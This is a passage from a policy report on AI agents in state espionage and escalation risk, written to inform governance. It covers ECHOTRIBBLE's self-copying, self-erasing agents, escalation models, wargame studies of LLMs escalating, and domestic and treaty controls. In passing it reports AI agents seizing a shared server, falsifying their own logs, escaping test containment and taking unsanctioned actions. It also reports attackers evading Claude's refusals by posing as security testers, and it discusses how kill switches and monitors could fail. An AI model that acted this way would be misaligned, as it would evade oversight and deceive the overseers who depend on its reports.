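Suppose the minister's service puts an agent in the computers that schedule the neighbour's military trains, with orders only to copy timetables. The neighbour's defenders find it and see that it has administrator-level access, which would also let it delete the timetables their army needs in a war. The neighbour assumes the agent is there for sabotage, puts troops on alert and sends some of them to the border by road before the railway can fail. The minister's satellites photograph the convoys. She calls up her reserves, and the neighbour concludes that it was right about the intrusion.

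The American scholar Ben Buchanan called this problem the cybersecurity dilemma in a 2017 book of that name. It is a version of the security dilemma, an older idea in international relations, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself frighten another into arming. Buchanan argued that computer networks make the dilemma worse because getting into them takes so long. A state that might need access in a war has to break in during peacetime. But states with no plans to attack also break in, to find out what their rivals are planning, and the victim finds the same kind of intruder in both cases.

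Defenders can sometimes tell espionage from preparation for sabotage by the choice of target. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of energy, water and transport organisations. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt those networks, because its targets and behaviour didn't fit ordinary espionage. China denied involvement. This reasoning works for a water company, which has few secrets worth stealing, but not for a military railway, which both spies and saboteurs would want to get into.

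An analyst who captures ordinary malware can often work out what it was built to do. AI agents remove this clue too, because an agent that chooses each action as it goes could do almost anything its access allows.

The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme shows how little may separate a spying agent from an attacking one. A document that Biddle obtained describes agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and able to identify and neutralise targets. According to Help Net Security, a question-and-answer sheet for contractors defines neutralising as disabling a target, permanently or temporarily, or deleting it from the system. Operators can set triggers in advance that determine what the agent attacks and where. Until it finds its target, the agent moves quietly from machine to machine and identifies what is on them, as an automated intelligence collector does.

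In an example from a presentation the Army showed to vendors in June 2026, someone loads an agent onto a laptop. The agent finds other possible targets on the same network, then builds copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC. The Army also wants its agents to report back as little as possible before they erase themselves.

This secrecy makes sense in an attack but would be a serious problem in a crisis. If the neighbour's government asked what the program in its railway network was for, the operators might not know how many copies there were or what they had done. They also could not use copies that had already erased themselves to help prove that the program had only gathered information.

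Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, worries about what an AI agent might damage while pursuing an enemy. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes him asking whether the agent might go through an American water utility that the enemy was operating from and take down the utility as well. If the utility were in a third country, that country would also have a grievance.

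The programme is for attack rather than spying, and is still in early prototyping. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that a human was in the loop for all of the command's AI agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He added that his staff regularly review which tasks agents could do alone. US Cyber Command, which directs the military's cyber operations, has ruled out fully autonomous deployment, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

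A rival may believe all of this and still be afraid, because it knows that the United States wants an agent that can explore a network and then disable part of it. If the rival finds an agent in its network, it can't check what would trigger the agent to attack.

The neighbour could easily stop the escalation, though, by disconnecting the scheduling computers and printing the timetables. The intruder then couldn't stop the trains, and the neighbour wouldn't need to put troops on the road. Most intrusions leave time for a response like this. Escalation is much harder to prevent if the agent has copied itself to machines the defenders haven't checked, or if the neighbour needs the system within hours and already expects a war.

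### Systems shared with nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors and networks a state uses to detect an attack and direct its nuclear forces. Some of these also serve conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect launches of both nuclear and conventional missiles. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this overlap entanglement. He argued in 2018 that a state might attack such a system to win a conventional war, and its opponent might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

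In a 2020 article, Acton described three ways cyber operations could lead a state to wrongly believe that its nuclear forces were under attack. The state could mistake espionage for an attack. Malware could spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. Or a third party could break in, and the state could blame its main opponent.

Automated collectors make the accidental spread easier to imagine. Suppose the minister's country and its neighbour both have nuclear weapons, and her service sends an automated agent to look for fuel deliveries. On a logistics server, the agent finds a password that also opens a satellite ground station. The station relays the army's radio traffic, which is useful for finding fuel, so the agent goes in. The station also relays warnings of missile launches, which are outside the agent's task.

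When the neighbour finds an intruder in its warning system, it has to consider that the minister may be about to disable the system. A state that expects to lose its warning system has a reason to move its missiles out of their bases while it still can. The minister's satellites will detect the launchers leaving, and she will have to consider whether the neighbour is preparing to attack.

A human hacker might have recognised what the ground station was and backed out. According to Tom's Hardware, William Marcellino, who studies military AI at RAND, told The Intercept that people trust a 19-year-old marine with live ammunition partly because he knows enough about the world to realise when he shouldn't do something. He said publicly available AI lacks this understanding.

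The service could give its agent a list of forbidden systems, but the neighbour keeps the layout of its nuclear command secret. The service would probably have to spy on those systems first to know which ones to put on the list.

The policy researchers who introduced the term HACCA in March 2026 regard a nuclear crisis of this kind as a possible strategic surprise. They accept that cyberattacks rarely risk leading to armed conflict. But they worry that highly capable agents would encourage states to run more operations against each other's military systems, and that if one accidentally affected something entangled with nuclear command, there might be little time to calm the situation.

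The best protection against escalation is that an intrusion into a ground station, unlike a missile on radar, does not show that an attack is under way. A state with several independent ways of detecting an attack can lose confidence in one and wait for the others. States with small or vulnerable nuclear forces are less able to wait. Horowitz and colleagues argue that these states are also the most likely to accept risky automation, because they fear that they could not otherwise retaliate after a first strike. The governments with the most reason to panic about an intrusion may therefore also leave the least time for a person to intervene.

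### Blaming the wrong state

In February 1998, while the United States was considering military action against Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators found within weeks that the hackers were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who advised them. Twenty years later, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and its code contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The American and British governments eventually blamed Russian military intelligence.

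People carried out both operations, and investigators had time to correct the first impression. In a crisis, a government would have to act on the first impression. The minister might find an intruder in her air defence network, conclude that it came from the neighbour and retaliate against the neighbour's network. The neighbour, which had done nothing, would see an unprovoked attack and respond.

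Shared AI tools make a first impression of who is behind an intrusion less reliable. Suppose that the neighbour is behind half of all intrusions into the minister's networks and uses a particular agent in 90 percent of them, while everyone else uses that agent in 10 percent of theirs. An intrusion that used the agent would then be 90 percent likely to be the neighbour's. If other groups started using the agent in 60 percent of their intrusions, that likelihood would fall to 60 percent. An automated defender that relied on last year's figures would still report 90 percent.

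States that want to avoid blame also have a reason to give agents more independence. According to the HACCA paper, people who rent servers for an agent or restart it after a shutdown leave traces that investigators can follow. An agent that does these things itself is harder to trace to the people behind it, but fewer people are watching it.

A government's denials also become less useful. Attribution includes working out who ordered an operation, but an agent that exceeds its instructions may do something nobody ordered. If the minister's agent entered the neighbour's air defence systems without orders, she might sincerely deny it. When the neighbour later traced the agent to her service, it would probably conclude that she had lied and be less likely to believe her next denial, even if that one were true.

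Waiting breaks this chain of escalation more easily than it breaks the others. A government can secure its network immediately and take a month to decide whom to punish, because quick retaliation is rarely more effective. The danger comes mainly from systems that identify an attacker and retaliate in a single automatic step.

### Automatic responses that feed on each other

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses, all within about half an hour. According to the official inquiry, an investment firm had set a program to sell a large number of futures contracts at a rate based on the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which increased the volume and made the first program sell faster. The futures market stopped falling after an automatic safeguard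 at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same general danger when AI systems adapt to one another. They can produce feedback loops in which an error that would be tolerable in one system grows as others respond to it. Each program in the crash could have been working as designed, and someone who tested it alone might have found nothing wrong.

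Suppose one country's automated defence system detects a program collecting intelligence on its networks and responds by searching a neighbour's networks for whoever sent it. The neighbour's system detects the search, raises its alert level and starts searching the first country's networks. Each side now has stronger evidence that the other is acting against it, but the new evidence comes entirely from the other side's response.

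A simple model shows when this dies down and when it doesn't. It is in the manner of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician who described arms races with equations. Let x be the minister's level of alert and y the neighbour's. In each round, both sides update their alert according to the other's last level:

next x = 1 + r × y

next y = 1 + r × x

The 1 is the suspicion each side would have anyway, and r is how strongly it reacts to the other. The table shows how suspicion changes if both sides start from zero.

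| r | Alert after 10 rounds | Alert after 26 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Settles at 5 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 26 | Rises by 1 every round |
| 1.1 | 16 | 109 | Rises ever faster |

At r = 1.1, both sides pass 100 after 26 rounds. That takes nearly four weeks if each round lasts a day, and diplomats could meet several times in that period, but it takes only 26 minutes if each round lasts a minute. The reactions are equally strong in both cases, so automation can be dangerous just by speeding up an exchange that people would otherwise have had time to stop.

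This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured r for two intelligence services, and a real alert level has a ceiling and costs money to maintain. Encouragingly, though, one side can stop the spiral in this model. If the neighbour reacts at 1.1 and the minister at 0.8, the neighbour's alert settles at 17.5 and hers at 15, leaving a tense but stable peace. The levels settle as long as the two sides' values of r multiply to less than 1, so one state can offset the other's strong reactions by reacting weakly enough itself.

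A defensive system can add to escalation if it breaks into foreign computers or if its alarms automatically raise troop readiness, because the other side may react to either. If it only closes a connection inside its own network, the other side loses some access but has little new to fear.

The automated defence announced by the US Army seems to be mostly of the safer kind. Its Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that detect and respond to malicious activity on Army networks. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said they would do this with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA, an American association for military communications and intelligence. He acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions.

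*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate without human input if an enemy killed a country's leaders or cut it off from cyberspace. Dubber and Lazar think this would appeal to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. A false alarm could cause such a system to start a conflict that no official had chosen. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber agent.

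The flash crash ended partly because one exchange could stop everyone from trading. No equivalent authority can pause the systems of two rival intelligence services, so each would have to build a pause into its own system and trust the other not to exploit it. Falling share prices also eventually attract buyers, who help stop the fall, but a rival on high alert gives the other side no similar incentive to de-escalate.

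### AI models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how five language models behave as leaders of states. In each simulation, the same model led all eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day, and chose among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, one peaceful, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack. They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

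None of the models de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the two weeks. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear action in any scenario, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose one about 7 percent of the time.

An opening cyberattack made surprisingly little difference. Of the four models with safety training, two had higher average scores than in the peaceful scenario and two had lower, and most of the changes were within the margin of error. This is mildly reassuring evidence that an intrusion need not set off a crisis, but these models date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

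*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

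At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

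Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior a great deal. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, an agency that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have greatly overestimated its restraint.

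The accidents in Payne's experiment most closely resemble the problem of automated espionage. Occasionally the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. This happened in 86 percent of games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, an accident had escalated a less extreme choice, though in one case that choice was already an expanded nuclear campaign. Some models tried to benefit from their accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now think it was unpredictable.

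The models also made a mistake familiar from human intelligence failures. Claude learned GPT-5.2's habits correctly but did not anticipate that they would change when time was running out. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

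Models may be more aggressive than people in the same position. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. He says the models were significantly more aggressive and were easily swayed by how the researchers framed the scenario. But the study's own summary reports considerable overall agreement between models and experts, alongside the differences. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than their models were.

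None of these studies tests an intelligence system very directly. An intelligence service's job is mostly to find out what other countries have done, but the software gave each player this information, with accidents in Payne's game as a partial exception. The models had to decide whether to threaten, attack or negotiate, which is a leader's job. Payne's game also ended with a winner, so a player that made concessions risked losing, whereas a real leader might accept a bad settlement to save a city from destruction.

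The results matter most if leaders ask models for advice or let them write the list of options. To study espionage, researchers could give each side's model incomplete network records, including some that show harmless spying, and count how often the model calls the spying an attack.

### Why espionage rarely leads to war

States have tolerated a lot of spying. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had stolen government personnel records on about 22 million people, including background checks for security clearances. American officials suspected China. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". Governments usually respond to such discoveries with expulsions, sanctions or indictments, and keep spying themselves.

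Armed responses to cyber operations are rare. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. States have generally responded even to destructive cyberattacks with sanctions or their own cyber operations. Although the cybersecurity dilemma seems to predict war, it has existed for decades without causing one.

Spying can also calm a rivalry. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American analysts reduce their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Americans wouldn't have believed a Soviet assurance to the same effect. If AI agents accurately show the minister that a neighbour isn't preparing for war, she has less reason to prepare for one herself. Operation RYAN showed that more reporting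 doesn't always have this effect, but its main fault was collecting signs of war for people who already expected one.

This history is strong evidence that a single act of espionage is unlikely to cause a war, but weaker evidence that a much larger number would be safe. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 intrusion in 100,000 causes a serious crisis. The chance of such a crisis in any year would be about 1 percent with 1,000 intrusions a year and 63 percent with 100,000. The real increase could be much smaller, because most of the additional intrusions would probably have less sensitive targets and governments might get used to them.

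Automation could change conditions that helped contain past conflicts. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller Cold War conflicts never grew into a war between the great powers because the great powers' leaders managed the danger, sometimes narrowly. The leaders could talk to each other, usually had hours to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. Slow human espionage does not change these conditions, and neither would an AI agent that waited for permission. Automatic retaliation within minutes would deprive leaders of the time to decide, and an AI agent that cannot identify the system it has broken into may not recognise a red line.

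Better intelligence collection can frighten a rival state even when it is accurate. Horowitz and colleagues note that nuclear forces survive largely because mobile missiles and submarines are hard to find and track, and that AI might make them easier to locate. They doubt that any state could soon do this quickly and reliably enough to disarm an opponent. But while a satellite that counts a neighbour's launchers once a month can reassure a government without threatening anybody, a system that tracked every launcher continuously would also produce a list of targets. The neighbour would have good reason to fear it, even if the government only wanted to confirm that the launchers had not left their bases.

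## Controls within a state

A government worried that its own AI agents could cause a crisis can restrain them without a rival's agreement. But most existing rules are meant for weapons or civilian products, and few clearly cover an agent that breaks into a foreign ministry's computers.

### American rules

President Biden, in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argued that the country would lose ground to competitors unless it adopted AI with "responsible speed". He also wanted agencies to protect privacy and civil rights while adopting it. An accompanying framework prohibited agencies from removing people from any action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and from circulating reports based only on AI output without a clear warning to readers. It required a risk assessment, testing and human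 oversight for some other uses, such as classifying someone as an insider threat or deploying malicious software that can rewrite itself unsupervised. Agencies could waive some of these safeguards.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced these rules with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", presumably including the framework. The new memorandum still requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, meaning that an agency can monitor and correct them. It prohibits unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying the law. It also gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the memorandum does not require the policy to be public, so outsiders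 may never learn whether an AI-written report still needs a warning.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil liberties group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump's memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The complaint has some merit, because agencies already had to obey the law, and a general reminder to do so restrains them less than a specific ban. But the old bans were also fragile, since one president created them with a signature and the next removed them the same way. The new memorandum also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

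The intelligence community's 2020 AI ethics principles call for agencies to keep people accountable and to be open about their methods where secrecy allows. The community's longstanding standards for analysis are more concrete and require analysts to describe how good their sources are and how uncertain their judgments are. A report that omits this breaks the standards whether a person or a model drafted it. Trump has told the agencies to revise all their relevant policies to fit his memorandum.

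The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is much stricter, but it doesn't apply to most of the systems this report covers. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) requires three senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the armed forces receive them. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system. It would require both approvals for a drone that chose human targets by itself, but neither for an agent like the one in the ECHOTRIBBLE documents, which would find and disable computers, or for software that estimates the chance of an invasion.

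Trump ordered the directive updated within the same 90 days. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for revising its definitions rather than starting again. No updated version seems to have appeared. Some of the directive's existing standards would suit cyber agents well. For example, a weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. A service could require the same of an agent in a foreign network.

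Rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, some projects were at an early stage, and 10 projects are too few to judge all 300. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest, which leaves too few employees to give much help to that many projects.

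The principles come from a memo, which the audit's director distinguished from a binding instruction. The Pentagon does have a binding instruction on the narrower subject of using AI to write its software. Since 8 September 2026, developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified, get a person's approval for changes to security-critical functions, and record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It isn't clear whether these rules would apply to an agent that writes its own code during an operation.

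### European, British and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act does not cover AI systems that a state or its contractors use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption is limited to those purposes, so if the police borrow a security service's face recognition system to find burglars, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU also has duties under the Act, even if some of its customers are intelligence agencies.

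The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has a similar gap. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these still respect human rights and democratic institutions. Older European law applies more directly. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception needs independent approval at the start, supervision while it runs and independent review afterwards. These safeguards apply to the interception itself, so replacing analysts with software wouldn't remove them.

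British law also regulates the intrusion rather than the tool. Before a British service intercepts messages or hacks into a computer, it usually needs a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister decides whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge then reviews the decision. In an urgent case, the judge can review it up to three working days after the warrant is issued. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the services' work and can consult a panel of technical experts, which partly solves the problem of overseers not understanding the systems they oversee.

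A warrant describes what a service intends to do, so it cannot prevent an AI agent from entering a computer by mistake. British services must report serious errors to the commissioner, and that duty would be useful because a foreign victim may never notice the intrusion. But one warrant can cover many targets, and a judge who approved an operation expecting a dozen officers to carry it out might have decided differently about ten thousand AI agents. A service could easily fix this by stating in the application how much of the work it plans to automate.

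China publishes much more about what its AI companies may offer the public than about limits on its own intelligence services. Its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights, but also requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. A Chinese AI company that objected to how a service used its model would therefore have little legal ground for refusing.

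### Permission, access and records

Policy researchers have proposed several controls on AI agents themselves. The researchers who introduced the term HACCA want senior government officials to authorise high-risk offensive operations on the basis of a written risk assessment. American law already has a similar requirement for covert action, which the president must approve in writing and report to Congress. But the legal definition excludes operations whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, as well as traditional counterintelligence, so applying this procedure to automated intelligence gathering would be a real change.

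The time needed depends on how many operations count as high-risk. If the minister's service runs 5,000 operations a year, classes 2 percent as high-risk and takes two hours to assess each of these, a senior official would spend five working weeks a year on the assessments. This is manageable, but the service decides which operations count as high-risk and has a reason to keep the number small. It may also make honest mistakes. For example, nobody would have classed the agent looking for fuel deliveries as high-risk, but it ended up in a missile-warning station.

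Sign-off would probably not have prevented most of the break-ins of 2026 either, since the companies thought they were running contained tests. It might have helped Anthropic, whose models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. An assessment that required someone to check the network connection could have exposed the mistake, but if staff had only been asked whether the test was isolated, they would have wrongly said yes and the test would have been signed off.

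Limiting an agent's access can work even when nobody has foreseen what the agent will try. The service gives each agent its own identity, with passwords that expire after the job and open only the systems the job requires. If an agent misbehaves, the service can cut off that identity without stopping the others, and can tell from its records which agent did what. Its security staff can enforce these limits through software, without relying on the agent to obey. In joint guidance in April 2024, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand recommended strict access controls, logging, and a full evaluation whenever an organisation adopts a new version of a model. That guidance was advisory and mostly concerned ordinary AI systems. Trump's 2026 memorandum ordered baseline security practices for national security agencies by early October.

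Tighter access would have been most useful at OpenAI, where agents that were supposed to work alone found a shared server and took control of it. But it will also make agents fail more often for lack of a password, which will tempt busy officers to give every agent access to everything. It also protects only the service's own systems. Once a collector has broken into a foreign network and stolen a password there, the foreign administrator's settings determine where it can go next.

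Action logs record what an agent did and which documents it used. The HACCA researchers also call for monitoring that checks an agent's condition and behaviour for anomalies during an operation. Because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records, a separate program should write the log to a place the agents can't reach. Logs were the only control that clearly revealed the intrusion into the Australian Medicare website, but this happened weeks later, so they helped to explain the intrusion but not to stop it. For an intelligence service, a complete log also creates a risk that a company might overlook, because it lists every target, method and success in one place and a foreign spy could steal it.

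An agent that has copied itself onto other people's computers is hard to stop. A fail-safe stop can solve part of this problem by requiring the agent to get fresh permission to continue. For example, each copy might shut down unless it receives a coded message every hour. The minister could then halt every copy in a crisis by stopping the messages, even if her service had lost track of where the copies were. But the neighbour's defenders might detect the messages, and an opponent who learned to block them could shut down the whole operation. The US Army wants its agents to communicate as little as possible, which conflicts with this kind of stop. The HACCA researchers acknowledge that many such safeguards are still immature.

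OpenAI interrupted its tests before the attack on Hugging Face but restarted them too soon, so more stops would not have prevented the attack. A useful rule would have required someone outside the testing team to approve the restart, which would have delayed testing by a few days.

### Vetting models and reviewing damage

Graves wants agencies to vet deployed models repeatedly, as they do employees. They would check a model again when its training changes, when its developer discovers a new kind of failure, or when the agency gives it a different job. A model that was safe when first tested can become unsafe later if an opponent finds a way to manipulate it.

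The number of test runs needed depends on how rare the bad behaviour is. If it occurs in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, a tester needs roughly 3/p runs when p is small. In AISI's hacking exercise, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, 13 runs would have been enough. At the rate Anthropic found in its own tests, 6 in 141,006, a tester would need about 70,000. An agency could run the first test every week but would probably run the second only for a new model. Neither would reveal a fault that appears only when the model detects that it isn't being tested.

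Vetting is also dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions by Anthropic's and AISI's agents all happened during tests. To vet a hacking agent safely every month, an agency needs an isolated network that someone other than the test's designers has inspected. Trump's memorandum calls for an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money.

Graves would give this work to an AI counterintelligence officer, who would have a security clearance, a background in counterintelligence and enough technical knowledge to understand what model auditors produce. The officer would work for the agency, not the supplier. The officer would start each day by asking which agents had opened which data and which reports they had helped write. The officer would also ask whether an agent behaved differently on important work than on routine work, and whether its written answers matched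 the findings of tools that inspect its internal activity.

In June 2026, OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board but let the test continue. An officer like this, whose job was to ask why hundreds of supposedly separate agents were writing to one another, might have read the messages before the test went on. But the officer would also need the power to suspend an agent over its users' objections, which Graves doesn't discuss. The Pentagon has had difficulty staffing its responsible-AI office, which suggests that such people may be hard to find and keep.

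If the officer discovers that a model has been distorting reports, Graves wants the agency to review the damage as it would after catching a human spy. The model's maker can't do this because it doesn't know which decisions relied on the reports. If the agency's provenance records show which model produced each report, the review can limit the harm from a failure, though it can't detect one.

Such a review could take a great deal of analysts' time. If a model helped with 200 reports a day for six months, there would be about 36,000 to check. At an hour each, that would take 20 analysts about a year. The agency would do better to start with the decisions it can still reverse, such as the minister's decision to move the brigade to the border, and work back to the reports behind them.

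### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict what a government does with its model by writing limits into the contract or training the model to refuse certain tasks. In 2026 a dispute over such limits reached the American courts.

*Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, published by The Vanguard USA, summarises a court petition that gives Anthropic's account of how its dispute with the Pentagon began. The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In September it insisted that Claude be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop all restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The talks failed, and on 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified the company that he had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.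 The designation prevented defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon argues that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use their tools, and that a private company should not have a veto. It also argues, on practical grounds, that a commander who relies on a model needs to know that it won't refuse an order halfway through an operation and that its maker won't alter it. In a June memorandum, Trump made this general policy by directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval.

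Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile foreign suppliers, and that Hegseth was punishing the company for its public views on AI safety. The company had also stated its limits openly, so the Pentagon could have bought another model. The law allows more than Anthropic would accept, because American agencies can buy some commercial data about Americans that they would need a warrant to collect themselves. An AI system could turn that data into detailed profiles of millions of people without any single purchase being illegal.

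Courts have split over the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them. She found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a company which had already built restrictions into Claude might add more. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat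 "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a known restriction is evidence of a future hidden one. A buyer can plan for a model that always refuses a task, but a model that its maker can secretly change might fail when soldiers need it. The Pentagon has a good reason to guard against secret changes, but it could do so by controlling updates and running the model on its own computers. These measures would leave Anthropic's stated restrictions in place, and the Pentagon objected to those as well.

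On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, though the ruling doesn't bar other parts of the government from using it.

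Supplier terms are a weak control on espionage. The government can change supplier or run an open-weight model, which its maker can't withdraw. Training a model to refuse is also unreliable, since the operators of GTG-1002 got around Claude's refusals by pretending to be security testers. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions would have prevented the accidental intrusions of 2026. But the dispute brought a disagreement about surveillance into open court, which secret rules and internal reviews seldom do. Trump's memorandum makes this less likely to happen again, because it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy.

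### Whether restraint helps rivals

The main objection to all these controls is that rivals won't adopt them. In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and describes competitors as using AI with little regard for human oversight. If the minister's service takes a week to approve each operation and the neighbour's takes a minute, the neighbour may learn her plans first.

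Graves replies that a lack of trust limits the use of AI more than slow adoption does. An agency that can't tell whether a model is distorting its reports gains little from installing it early. The operators of GTG-1002 had a similar problem when Claude gave them passwords that didn't work. A careless rival may also be easier to deceive, because it has no records showing where a false report entered its system.

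Her reply works much better for some controls than for others. Testing, access limits and logs make a system more dependable, so a service might want them even if it cared only about winning. Senior sign-off and bans on certain targets mainly protect other people. If the minister forbids her agents to enter any system that might be part of the neighbour's nuclear command, she will lose some accurate and valuable intelligence, and the neighbour may go on collecting the same kind of intelligence about her state. She would have to justify the ban by the crisis it might prevent.

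## Agreements between states

A state would give up less by banning its systems from entering nuclear command systems if its neighbour accepted the same ban. Rival states have made similar agreements about warships, satellites and nuclear accidents, but apparently not yet about automated spying.

### Espionage in international law

No general treaty bans espionage in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to how existing law applies to cyber operations, concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself but that the method may be, as when a state steals an embassy's files, which the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects. States can also punish spies under their own criminal law.

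States disagree about whether merely entering a foreign computer violates sovereignty. France declared in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of its systems by a state may violate its sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024 and called all such access unlawful. But Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no such specific rule beyond the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. The African Union's position implies that the minister's agent broke the law when it logged in, while under the British position it can probably copy railway timetables lawfully.

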